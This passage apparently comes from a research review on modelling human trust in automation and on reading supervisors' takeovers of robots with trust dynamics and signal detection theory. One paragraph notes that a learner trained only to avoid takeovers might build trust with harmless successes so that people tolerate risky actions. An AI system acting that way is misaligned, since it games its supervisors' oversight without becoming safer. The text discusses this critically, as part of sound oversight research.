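Muir and Moray (1996) tested this account in two experiments with a simulated plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Trust correlated highly with use of the automation, and people preferred manual control when they distrusted it.

Distrust also spread within a component, but not to other, independent components. If a pump's display was inaccurate, people trusted the pump's control system less, even though that system worked well. Similarly, a supervisor might lose confidence in a robot's grasping after seeing its battery indicator fail.

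In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment on how trust changes over time, participants ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

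In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) repeated Muir and Moray's experiment at the University of Tsukuba with a reprogrammed milk plant and 12 male students, then ran a further version with engineering students. Trust again grew with experience. Faults had a relatively small effect on trust, and it recovered if the machine then worked without errors. The replication contradicted the original findings on how trust develops. It tested a sequence in which people first trust a machine on faith, then because they find it dependable, and finally because they can predict it, but dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout.

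### An equation for trust and an equation for use

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their participants' ratings. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising give, it is roughly

T_t = 0.57T_{t−1} − 0.74F_t + 0.30F_{t−1} + 0.062Y_t − 0.013Y_{t−1}.

T_t is trust on trial *t*, on a scale from 1 to 10. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4, with 0 for no fault. Y is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Faults and performance have separate terms, so in the model a fault can lower trust even when it doesn't lower output, as Muir and Moray observed.

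If performance stays at 80% and there are no faults, trust settles at 9.1. A fault of size 4 lowers it to about 6.2. If the fault lasts only one trial, trust recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and then rises slowly. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling towards 5.0. Including trials before the previous one did not improve the fit, although older events still have a fading influence through T_{t−1}.

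Trust alone doesn't determine use in this account. In 1994, Lee and Moray published a second equation, for the percentage of control that a person leaves automatic:

U_t = φU_{t−1} + A₁(T_t − SC_t) + A₂b + e_t.

The terms have the following meanings:

- φU_{t−1} is the influence of past use. A person who left the pump on automatic during the last trial tends to do so again.
- A₁(T_t − SC_t) is the influence of trust minus *self-confidence*, SC, which is how well the person thinks they can run the plant by hand.
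- A₂b is *individual bias*, a person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control.
- e_t is random variation.

For example, let φ be 0.6, let each point of difference between trust and self-confidence add 8 percentage points, and let the bias add 20. A person with a trust of 8 and a self-confidence of 6 settles at 90% automatic control. If their trust drops to 5, they leave 66% automatic on the next trial and 52% on the one after that, and approach 30% if nothing else changes. (These weights are invented.)

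In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that a model of this kind explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used automatic control. In a further experiment, he found that the model also described people's choices under different faults, and that the biases it assigned to people matched their general attitudes to automation.

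These percentages don't show how much trust contributes, because the equation also includes past use and individual bias. Suppose someone leaves a pump on automatic for 30 trials and then controls it by hand for 20. After the first trial, a rule that always predicts the previous choice is wrong only once, but that error is at the takeover, the event a learning algorithm needs to explain.

### Staying with the current mode

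The 1994 equation can predict that a person will use automatic control for 60% of a trial, but people rarely divide their time like this. In the data used in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006), participants spent nearly every trial entirely in automatic or entirely in manual control. Gao and Lee therefore model the decision between the two as a preference that builds up until it crosses a threshold. They adapted this idea from decision field theory, which describes how people deliberate before choosing.

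The supervisor has a belief about how capable the automation is, B_A, and another about their own manual control, B_M. Trust moves part of the way towards the first belief at every step, and self-confidence moves towards the second:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n − 1) + s·B_A(n) + noise,

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n − 1) + s·B_M(n) + noise.

The number *s* controls how quickly these attitudes change. At s = 1 they match the current beliefs immediately, and at s = 0 the beliefs have no effect on them. The preference for automation is P = T − SC. A person using automation takes over when P falls below −θ, and a person in manual control hands control back when P rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, people stay in their current mode.

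The following example uses Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 and a starting preference of 0.30. For simplicity, it has no noise, and the supervisor always knows how much better or worse the automation is than manual control. The automation normally has an advantage of 0.3, but a fault lasting two steps turns this into a disadvantage of 0.7.

| Step | Automation's advantage | Preference for automation | Control |
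|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.45 | Manual |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.08 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.11 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.21 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.28 | Automatic |

The supervisor takes over on the second step of the fault but hands control back only on the fifth step after the fault ends. From step 4 they prefer automation but still control the plant by hand. An algorithm that treats every step of an intervention as evidence of disapproval would be wrong about steps 4 to 6.

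The thresholds are the same distance from zero, so the model doesn't require stronger evidence for switching back than for switching away. The return is slow here because the automation's normal advantage is smaller than its disadvantage during the fault. If the advantage were 0.7 after the fault, the supervisor would hand control back on the second step. If it were 0.25, they could hand it back only with some random variation, because the preference would level off below 0.27.

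The delay can become much longer if the supervisor can judge the automation only while it is in control. Gao and Lee assume that the supervisor's belief about the automation then drifts back towards its initial value during manual control, by one-fiftieth of the remaining distance per step. Suppose the automation's capability is 1.0 normally and 0 during the fault, manual capability is always 0.7, and the supervisor starts with accurate beliefs about both. After the same two-step fault, they would keep control for about 175 steps. A robot's supervisor is often in this position, because while they hold the controller they can't see what the robot would have done.

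Gao and Lee use this difference to explain why trust recovers quickly in some studies and slowly in others. The delay may also depend on the stakes. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for European air traffic control, cites an experiment in which people took longer to re-engage automation after a failure when the risk was high. In Gao and Lee's model, a higher θ for risky decisions would produce this delay, but it would also delay the takeover.

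### What the fit shows about inertia

The data came from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults affected either automatic or manual control and grew over ten trials. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee simulated 100 supervisors under the same conditions, and the simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how participants as a group used the automation.

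They also varied the settings one at a time in the condition with the best fit. The results help show which parts of the model matter.

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 79% |
| Trust follows beliefs immediately (s = 1) | 77% |
| Beliefs follow capability immediately | 80% |
| Trust ignores beliefs (s = 0) | 38% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Higher threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

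The model needs a threshold of about the right size, but it does nearly as well, or slightly better, when either trust or beliefs change immediately. Gao and Lee don't report a version in which both change immediately. The data on use are therefore good evidence that people tend to stay in their current mode, but much weaker evidence that they do so because trust changes slowly. Someone might keep control because switching is a nuisance, for example.

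The ratings are more direct evidence about trust. In the same condition, simulated values correlated with average ratings at 0.90 for trust and 0.86 for self-confidence, although the averages came from only six people. In another condition, the correlation for self-confidence was 0.47, largely because one participant lost confidence abruptly when a fault began. Gao and Lee tuned several of the model's settings to fit these experiments, and they acknowledge that the model needs testing on data from other tasks.

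In the simulations, the probability of using automation followed an S-shaped curve:

P(automatic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5.13(T − SC + 0.09))).

When trust equals self-confidence, the probability that the supervisor relies on the machine is 61%. It rises to 88% if trust is 0.3 higher and falls to 25% if trust is 0.3 lower. The curve fits the simulated supervisors almost perfectly, and Gao and Lee note that earlier experiments with people also found an S-shaped relationship. The curve resembles MILE's probit rule, except that the probability depends on the supervisor's general opinion of the machine, not on a forecast of its next action.

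### Estimating trust from takeovers

A robot can treat its supervisor's trust as a hidden quantity and estimate it from what the supervisor does, since it can't stop to ask for a rating after every movement. Xu and Dudek's *OPTIMo* (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model) does this for teams in which a person and a robot have unequal roles, such as supervisor and worker.

The calculation also uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a supervisor has either low or high trust, and the robot considers both equally likely. When the robot reaches for a wine glass, a supervisor with low trust takes over 80% of the time and one with high trust 10% of the time. A takeover raises the probability of low trust from 50% to 89%, and letting the robot continue lowers it to 18%.

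Trust also changes with what the robot does, so the robot's actions can affect later takeovers. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that accounts for this. The planner is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The robot has to clear plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and the person can stop it and do the job themselves.

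In the published example, the robot moved the three plastic bottles first. It picked up the glass only at the fifth step, when it estimated that trust was high enough. A planner that ignored trust started with the glass, which offered the highest immediate reward, and a person with low initial trust intervened straight away. Chen and colleagues tested the approach with 201 people online and 20 working with a real robot. They describe the interventions that the simpler planner caused as unnecessary.

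The order in which the robot moves objects matters because early successes can build trust. Suppose a supervisor with low trust interrupts 30% of the robot's attempts to move a bottle, and one with high trust interrupts 5%. Each time the robot moves a bottle successfully, a supervisor with low trust has a 30% chance of switching to high trust. After three bottles without a takeover, the probability that the supervisor has low trust falls from 50% to about 9%. The chance that the supervisor will stop the robot when it tries to move the glass falls from 45% to 16%, although the robot is no better at handling glasses.

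A learner trained only to avoid takeovers may learn, if it can remember earlier interactions, that harmless successes make people more tolerant of risky actions. Fewer takeovers would then show that it had become better at gaining trust, but not that it had become safer. Chen and colleagues' planner has less incentive to stop at gaining trust because it is also rewarded for performing the task well.

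Estimating trust from takeovers also requires separating trust from the stakes. Someone who stops the robot from handling the glass but not the plastic bottles may have moderate trust in it, or may not care what happens to the bottles. A takeover also doesn't show whether the supervisor doubted the machine's capability or its intention. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people online whether they would delegate control to a simulated drone, and found that judgements of both correlated strongly with overall trust.

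*OPTIMo* and the table-clearing planner are part of a growing group of models. *When To Seek Help* (2024) argues that a robot supervised by a person needs a model of how trust affects human behaviour, both to infer the person's trust and to predict what they will do. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain model trust and self-confidence together because both affect whether people rely on a machine.

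### The same action on day one and day thirty

A supervisor can stop an action on the first day and tolerate it a month later without any change in their goals. Suppose the true chance of a fall on the ledge robot's short route, *p*, is 0.04 throughout. The supervisor deducts 100 points for a fall and takes over when they estimate that the value gap, 100*p* − 6, is more than 2. They don't know *p*, but at first they estimate it as 0.10, as firmly as if they had seen one fall in ten runs. Their estimated gap is 4, so they take over.

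During the next month, the supervisor watches a colleague run the robot on the short route 40 times, and it falls once. The supervisor has now seen the equivalent of two falls in 50 runs, so they estimate *p* as 0.04. The gap is −2, and they leave the robot alone.

An algorithm that assumes the supervisor knew the true value of *p* all along would misinterpret this change. It would infer from the early takeovers that the supervisor deducts more than 200 points for a fall, since 0.04 × 200 − 6 = 2, and from their later absence that the deduction is less than 200. If it combined equal numbers of early and late visits and assumed, as MILE does, that the probability of a takeover rises gradually with the gap, it would estimate about 200 points, twice what the supervisor would actually deduct.

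Discarding the early data would help in this example, because the supervisor's belief became more accurate. But trust can also grow beyond what a machine's reliability justifies. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An algorithm that counted every step without a takeover as approval would have treated that full day of faulty navigation as good.

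How much a failure on day thirty lowers trust depends on the model. In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same amount however long the person has used the machine. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) criticises the dynamic Bayesian networks often used to estimate trust for lacking a mathematical account of how trust stabilises over repeated work with the same robot. It recommends a Beta distribution, which the supervisor in the example already uses. One more fall would raise the supervisor's estimate of *p* from 0.10 to 0.18 on the first day, but only from 0.04 to 0.06 after 50 runs.

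Self-confidence can also affect when a supervisor takes over. In Gao and Lee's data, it rose markedly when participants used manual control during automation faults. A supervisor who repeatedly has to rescue a robot may therefore become more confident with the controller and continue to step in often after the robot has improved. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues conclude that faults in the system reduce trust, while a person's own accidents reduce self-confidence.

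Confidence in catching a machine's mistakes may have the opposite effect on takeovers to confidence in manual control. A driver who is sure they can brake in time may let an automated car continue for longer. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) studies how drivers' moment-to-moment trust relates to this kind of confidence. A model that used a single self-confidence score for both skills could predict more takeovers when there would be fewer, or the reverse.

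If the robot is also learning during the month, the supervisor may take over less often because the robot behaves better, because they trust it more, or both. Researchers could separate these causes by showing the supervisor the same recorded movements on day one and day thirty and asking when they would step in.

### Do changes in trust cause takeovers?

The correlation between trust and use doesn't establish that trust causes people to use automation. A faulty pump gives people a reason both to lower their trust rating and to switch to manual control. Someone who felt nothing about the pump, but could see that it was delivering the wrong flow, would also switch.

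The timing of the ratings adds to the problem. In the 1992 experiment, people gave their ratings after each trial. The 1994 equation relates use on a trial to trust and self-confidence on the same trial. If those ratings also came afterwards, people who had just run a pump by hand might have rated it low partly to justify their choice. Using ratings from the previous trial would test prediction more fairly, though a lasting fault could still affect both the earlier rating and the later choice.

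A stronger experiment would change trust without changing the machine. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that an earlier version of the pump had often failed, then give everyone the same working pump. If the participants who were told this took over more often, the information must have been the cause. It might have changed their estimate of the pump's reliability rather than a separate feeling of trust, but a learning algorithm could use the result either way. Some participants should give no ratings, in case being asked about trust changes how they behave.

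Whether people switch control may also depend on factors other than trust. Lee and See point out that a person may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, a warehouse worker who watches five robots may distrust one but be too busy rescuing another to take over. The log would show no takeover, and an algorithm that ignored workload would infer that the worker trusted the robot and its behaviour.

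Workload can affect the return to automation differently from the takeover. Victor Riley, a researcher whose comments appear in Raeth and Reising's report, suggests that if automation mainly saves effort and the pilot can do the task by hand, a failure matters more to the pilot than a recovery. The pilot would then switch the automation off quickly and turn it back on slowly. Gao and Lee's model leaves out this asymmetry because it uses equal thresholds for taking over and returning to automation. Separate thresholds could capture it, but researchers would need to observe enough switches in both directions to estimate them.

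Instructions and defaults also affect when people take over. Participants in the orange juice experiment had to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling any, and could use whichever mode they liked. Each trial began in automatic control, so doing nothing counted as using the automation. People with the same level of trust might show a very different pattern of takeovers if they worked for a company that told them to keep the automation on, or blamed them for accidents that happened while it was on.

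Trust can also reduce takeovers by changing where people look. In Muir and Moray's experiments, people monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee found that people checked untrusted automation more often. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues report Moray's argument that checking a highly reliable system less often is rational and not necessarily complacent. A supervisor on day thirty may therefore leave a mistake alone because they judged it acceptable, or because they were looking elsewhere when it happened.

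## Takeovers as yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty

A supervisor who watches closely can still miss a mistake, or see one that isn't there. From across a room, a robot drifting towards the ledge may look much like one walking straight with a slight wobble. *Signal detection theory* is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to take over. It measures separately how well someone can tell the two cases apart and how much evidence they need before they act.

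### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose the supervisor watches the robot in short episodes and in each one forms an impression, *x*, of how strongly it is drifting. The impression varies with the lighting, the camera angle and the robot's wobble, so some episodes without an error look worse than some with one. In the standard version of the theory, *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 when there is no error, and the same curve shifted to the right when there is one.

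The distance between the two averages is the *sensitivity*, d′. At d′ = 0 the supervisor can only guess, and at d′ = 5 they are almost always right. The *criterion*, *c*, is the value of *x* above which they take over. Its zero point is halfway between the two averages, so a positive criterion means that the supervisor leans towards leaving the robot alone. (In MILE, *c* is the takeover cost.)

Each episode has one of four outcomes:

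| | Supervisor takes over | Supervisor leaves the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Warranted takeover (a "hit") | Missed error |
| No error | Unneeded takeover (a "false alarm") | Correct restraint |

A lower criterion leads to more warranted takeovers but also more unneeded ones. Only a higher d′ can increase warranted takeovers while reducing unneeded ones.

Both quantities can be estimated from counts. Let H be the share of episodes with an error in which the supervisor takes over, and F the share of episodes without one in which they do. Then

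d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z is the inverse of the function Φ in MILE's formula, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A supervisor who takes over in 38 of 50 episodes with an error and 89 of 950 without one has H = 0.76 and F = 0.094. Their d′ is about 2.0 and their criterion about 0.3.

The formulas give no finite value if the supervisor catches every error, because z(1) is infinite. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) avoid this in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. Even with this correction, estimates are unreliable when errors are rare. With five errors and nine unneeded takeovers in 100 episodes, the estimate of d′ is 1.5 if the supervisor caught three of the errors and 2.7 if they caught all five.

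### The best criterion when errors are rare

A supervisor who wants to keep costs low should take over when the expected cost of leaving the robot alone is higher than the expected cost of stepping in:

P(error | x) × C_miss > P(no error | x) × C_unneeded.

This assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *b* be the *base rate*, the share of all episodes that contain an error, and let L(x) be the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the impression *x* is with an error as without one. By Bayes' rule, the condition becomes

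L(x) > L\*, where L\* = (1 − b)/b × C_unneeded/C_miss.

For two bell curves with the same spread, L(x) = exp(d′x), so the best criterion is c = ln(L\*)/d′.

Suppose errors occur in 5% of episodes, a missed error costs 10 points, an unneeded takeover costs 1, and d′ is 2. Then L\* is 19 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the best criterion is 0.64/2 = 0.32. The supervisor takes over in Φ(1 − 0.32), or about 75%, of the episodes with an error and in Φ(−1 − 0.32), or about 9%, of the others. In 1,000 episodes, that gives:

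| | Takes over | Leaves alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| No error | 89 | 861 | 950 |

Only 38 of the 127 takeovers, or about 30%, follow a real error. No other criterion would do less harm overall, so the low share doesn't mean that the supervisor is nervous or careless. Because a miss is ten times as bad as an unneeded takeover, they should step in whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 11, and when the chance is close to that, there is usually no error.

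An algorithm that labels the robot's behaviour as bad whenever the supervisor takes over would therefore be wrong in 70% of takeovers. The supervisor could provide more accurate labels by waiting for stronger evidence. With a criterion of 0.91, half of their takeovers would follow real errors, but they would miss 23 errors instead of 12, and the total penalty would rise from about 210 points to 260.

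The takeovers are still informative, because they are eight times as likely when there is an error as when there isn't. As with the random slips in RLIF's model, repeated takeovers are stronger evidence if the supervisor's mistakes are independent. But if a shadow makes the path look crooked, the supervisor may make the same mistake on every visit, and repetition won't correct the label. The absence of a takeover is more reliable here, since only about 1.4% of the episodes the supervisor leaves alone contain an error.

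A rule that flagged every real error would predict only 30% of these takeovers. Uncertain evidence may therefore partly explain why rules predicted takeovers with low accuracy in the Q-OIL study.

The best criterion depends on the base rate, which normally falls as the learner improves. The next table uses the same costs and d′ as before.

| Episodes with an error | L\* | Errors that prompt a takeover | Good episodes interrupted | Takeovers that follow an error |
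|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 93% | 29% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 75% | 9% | 30% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% | 22% |

When only 1% of episodes contain an error, this supervisor's best policy is to let more than half of the errors pass. Doubling the penalty for a miss halves L\*, so the supervisor lets fewer errors pass. A risk-averse supervisor would appear this way in the model.

### Adding an alarm

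Many supervisors work with an automatic monitor that alerts them to abnormal conditions. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse such systems in automated factories, aircraft flight decks and power-plant control rooms. The person and the monitor each have a sensitivity and a criterion, and the quality of the final decision depends on all four.

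Robinson and Sorkin proposed the *contingent criterion* model in the same year. In this model, the person uses one criterion when the alarm sounds and another when it is silent. The alarm changes the probability of an error, and this new probability replaces the base rate in the formula for L\*. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* shows the calculation when misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the same method works when a miss is worse.

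Suppose the ledge robot has an alarm that sounds for 80% of errors and 10% of good episodes. As before, the supervisor's d′ is 2 and errors occur in 5% of episodes.

| Alarm | Chance of an error | Best criterion | Errors that prompt a takeover | Good episodes interrupted | Takeovers that follow an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 30% | −0.72 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Silent | 1.2% | 1.07 | 47% | 2% | 22% |

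Together, the supervisor and the alarm catch 43 of the 50 errors in 1,000 episodes, up from 38 without the alarm, and cause 53 unneeded takeovers, down from 89. The gain would be smaller if both tended to make the same mistakes, for instance because they use the same camera.

The log should record whether the alarm sounded. Without this information, the supervisor appears inconsistent, interrupting a slight wobble at one moment and ignoring a clear one the next. An algorithm would also give every takeover the same weight, even though a takeover after an alarm is more than twice as likely to follow a real error as one without an alarm.

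### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished between two responses to an alarm system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is doing nothing when it is silent. This is a narrower use of "reliance" than in research on trust, where it means leaving a machine in control. A person can comply without relying, for example by stopping a robot at every alarm but still checking it when the alarm is silent.

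Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, measured both in 41 students who had to keep a moving circle on target while searching drone photographs for people. The students could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic aid announced "danger" or "safe", and was right 70% of the time when it announced "danger" and 84% of the time when it announced "safe". Schuler and Yang counted a response as *blind* if the participant followed the aid without looking at the photographs.

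Blind compliance rose from 29% in the first quarter of the 100 trials to 54% in the last, and blind reliance rose from 44% to 65%. In the last quarter, 31 of the 41 participants were split about evenly between those who followed nearly every alarm blindly and those who almost never did. Scores on the search task hardly changed, while tracking scores rose from 156 to 202, so participants seem to have used the aid mainly to free their attention for tracking.

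When a supervisor follows alarms blindly, their takeovers reflect the rule that engineers built into the software, including its mistakes. The same is true of requests for help in a robot-gated system.

Designers also have to decide whether an alarm should err towards false alarms or misses. Schuler and Yang cite earlier work in which false alarms harmed the joint performance of person and machine more than misses did. But the thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found no evidence of this difference in simulated baggage screening with a 95% reliable aid, so the effect may depend on the task or on how often the alarm is wrong.

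### Do people move the criterion far enough?

Bartlett and McCarley tested how people use advice in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in random-dot images with a split of only 52 to 48. An aid with a d′ of 3, which was right 93% of the time, gave its answer before each image appeared. Participants knew its accuracy, could overrule it, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

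According to the theory, participants should shift their criterion a lot here. After the aid answers "orange", they should need strong evidence to answer "blue". The table compares the actual distance between participants' criteria after the aid's two answers with the best distance, which follows from the model errors that Bartlett and McCarley report.

| Experiment | What the aid showed | Increase in d′ with the aid | Distance between criteria | Best distance |
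|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer and strength of evidence | 0.48 | 1.26 | 2.66 |
| 2 | Answer only | 0.55 | 1.33 | 2.58 |
| 3 | As in 1, with points for accuracy | 0.58 | 1.27 | 2.82 |

People moved the criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. They were right about 90% of the time with the aid's help, but would have done better by accepting its answer on every trial. Neither showing the strength of the aid's evidence nor awarding points made a clear difference.

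Earlier studies also found shifts that were too small. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this account a "sluggish" version of the contingent criterion model. But Bartlett and McCarley point out that a shift doesn't prove that people adjust a criterion at all. Someone who first made up their own mind, then sometimes gave in to the aid when they disagreed, would also appear to have two criteria. A model in which people defer to the aid on a random 93% of trials came closest to matching participants' sensitivity, but it predicted much larger differences between the two criteria than participants showed. None of the seven models that Bartlett and McCarley compared fitted both measures well.

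Overconfidence is another possible explanation. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI system's predictions, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. This fits the formula c = ln(L\*)/d′, under which someone who believes their d′ is twice its true value will move their criterion half as far as they should.

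An algorithm that assumes supervisors choose the best criterion could draw the wrong conclusion if they shift it too little. In the first worked case, a supervisor who shifted the criterion only half as far as they should would set it at 0.16 instead of 0.32. The algorithm would infer that a missed error is about 14 times as bad for them as an unneeded takeover, when the true figure is 10.

These results may not apply directly to people who supervise robots. Participants in the dot experiments received feedback after every decision, both kinds of mistake counted equally, and neither colour was rare. A robot's supervisor usually has none of these advantages in learning where to set a criterion.

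### People who oversee AI decisions

Researchers have recently begun using signal detection theory to study people who check the output of AI systems, for example in medicine or recruitment. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people detect errors reliably. They propose measuring both overseers' sensitivity to errors and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report one. Better explanations or training may raise sensitivity, whereas a warning about the consequences of mistakes may only lower the criterion.

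In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) show that the design of an AI assistant can move the criterion. They asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in puzzles of 16 words. Some participants had no help, some received recommendations from a system that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

Without help, participants needed a lot of evidence to say that a theme was present (their average criterion was 1.16). A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Tools that gave no recommendation did not change it significantly. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift in criterion.

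For the ledge supervisor, a shift of 0.34 would raise the share of errors that prompt a takeover from 75% to 85% and the share of good episodes interrupted from 9% to 16%, although the supervisor would be no better at telling errors from good episodes. An algorithm might infer that the robot had become worse or that the supervisor now minded errors more, when only the display had changed.

But Benk and Miller's experiment didn't measure readiness to overrule an AI system, because a "yes" meant that the theme was present, whether or not the AI system had recommended that answer. Each person also made only 20 judgements, which makes individual estimates rough. Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task did not affect the criterion, and they conclude from this that experts are as susceptible as novices. A stronger test would compare how far recommendations moved the criterion in each group.

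Comparisons between studies depend on what each study counts as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. If "yes" instead means taking over, accepting incorrect advice is a miss. Swapping the definitions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so a negative criterion in that study means people were reluctant to overrule the system. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* is closer to a typical takeover because its participants had to confirm or reject information that an AI system had extracted.

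### When it is unclear what counts as an error

All these calculations require knowing which episodes contained an error. Laboratory tasks have a right answer, but a supervisor who takes over usually prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done. Someone has to judge the episode afterwards, and small mistakes in this judgement have large effects when errors are rare.

Suppose that, in the first worked case, reviewers put 5% of the episodes in the wrong category at random. They mark 95 of the 1,000 episodes as errors, but half of those are fine. The supervisor took over in only 42% of the episodes marked as errors, so the supervisor's measured d′ is 1.1, although the true value is 2. A study might wrongly conclude that the supervisor, rather than the reviewers, needs training.

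Sometimes no correct label exists. Langer and colleagues note that people can judge whether an output is unfair only after choosing a standard of fairness. Two overseers with equally good eyesight and judgement may apply different standards, and each will appear to have low sensitivity when scored by the other's. Similarly, when a robot passes half a metre from a person, one supervisor may consider it rude and another efficient.

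Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, relax the assumption that every event belongs to one of two categories. An event can instead be an error to some degree. If reviewers rate a close pass as 0.6 of an error and the supervisor takes over, the takeover counts as 0.6 warranted and 0.4 unneeded. This suits borderline cases, but someone still has to decide how to rate each event.

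The assumption that both bell curves have the same spread is also doubtful. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes this assumption as a feature of simple models. Good walking tends to look much the same each time, while errors range from a slight drift to a run straight at the edge, so impressions of errors may vary more.

Suppose impressions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in good episodes, and 2 with a standard deviation of 2 in episodes with an error. A supervisor who takes over when the impression is above 1 has a measured d′ of 1.5. If the supervisor instead waits until it is above 2, the measured d′ rises to 2.0, even though the supervisor is no better at telling the two kinds of episode apart. Researchers can check for unequal spreads by measuring H and F at several criteria, for instance under different instructions, and plotting z(H) against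 z(F). The slope is 1 if the spreads are equal and 0.5 in this example.

### Evidence that builds up over time

A supervisor watches continuous behaviour, and how the researcher divides it into episodes affects the results. Suppose a supervisor makes 10 unneeded takeovers in 1,000 seconds of good walking. F is 10% with ten-second episodes and 1% with one-second episodes. If each error counts once either way, the shorter episodes raise the measured d′ by about 1.

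*Evidence accumulation* models don't need fixed episodes, because the supervisor decides when they have seen enough. The supervisor keeps a running total of the evidence and takes over when the total reaches a *bound*. Gao and Lee's model of trust is similar, but its total is a preference for automatic or manual control, and it changes over minutes or hours.

For example, suppose the supervisor gets a new impression of the robot at each of its 10 steps per second. Each impression *x* is weak evidence, with a sensitivity of only d₁ = 0.5, and adds d₁x to a running total. The total starts at zero and equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for everything seen so far. It rises by an average of d₁²/2, or 0.125, per step during an error and falls at the same rate during good walking.

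If the supervisor takes over when the evidence favours an error by B to 1, the bound is ln B. A run without an error has at most a 1/B chance of ever reaching this bound, because any sequence of impressions that reaches it is at least B times as likely with an error as without one. During an error, reaching the bound takes about ln B / (d₁²/2) steps on average.

| Sensitivity of one glimpse | Odds required, B | Average time to a takeover | Greatest chance of an unneeded takeover |
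|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 seconds | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.7 seconds | 1% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.5 seconds | 10% |

The model thus explains some late takeovers without assuming that the supervisor was slow to move or distracted. An obvious mistake produces strong evidence and a prompt takeover, whereas a subtle one may continue for several seconds before the supervisor is sure. A fixed-width blame window would then be too long for obvious mistakes and too short for subtle ones.

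The simple version needs two changes before it can describe a supervisor. First, it must allow for errors that begin at any time. If the total keeps falling during ten minutes of good walking, it will take far too long to reach the bound when something goes wrong. The supervisor could keep the total from falling below zero, but then random variation will eventually carry it to the bound in any long run, so the supervisor will sometimes interrupt even a faultless robot.

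Second, waiting becomes more dangerous as the robot approaches the edge. A sensible supervisor would lower the bound as time runs out, accepting weaker evidence. An algorithm that assumed a constant bound would wrongly treat these quicker takeovers as stronger evidence of an error.

Supervisors with different bounds can take the same average time to take over after an error, so that time alone is not enough to identify the bound. A supervisor who requires odds of 10 to 1 and has a sensitivity of 0.5 per glimpse takes 1.8 seconds on average, and so does one who requires odds of 100 to 1 and has a sensitivity of 0.71. The first may interrupt up to 10% of good runs and the second at most 1%, so a researcher could distinguish them by counting unneeded takeovers, if someone can tell which takeovers were unneeded.

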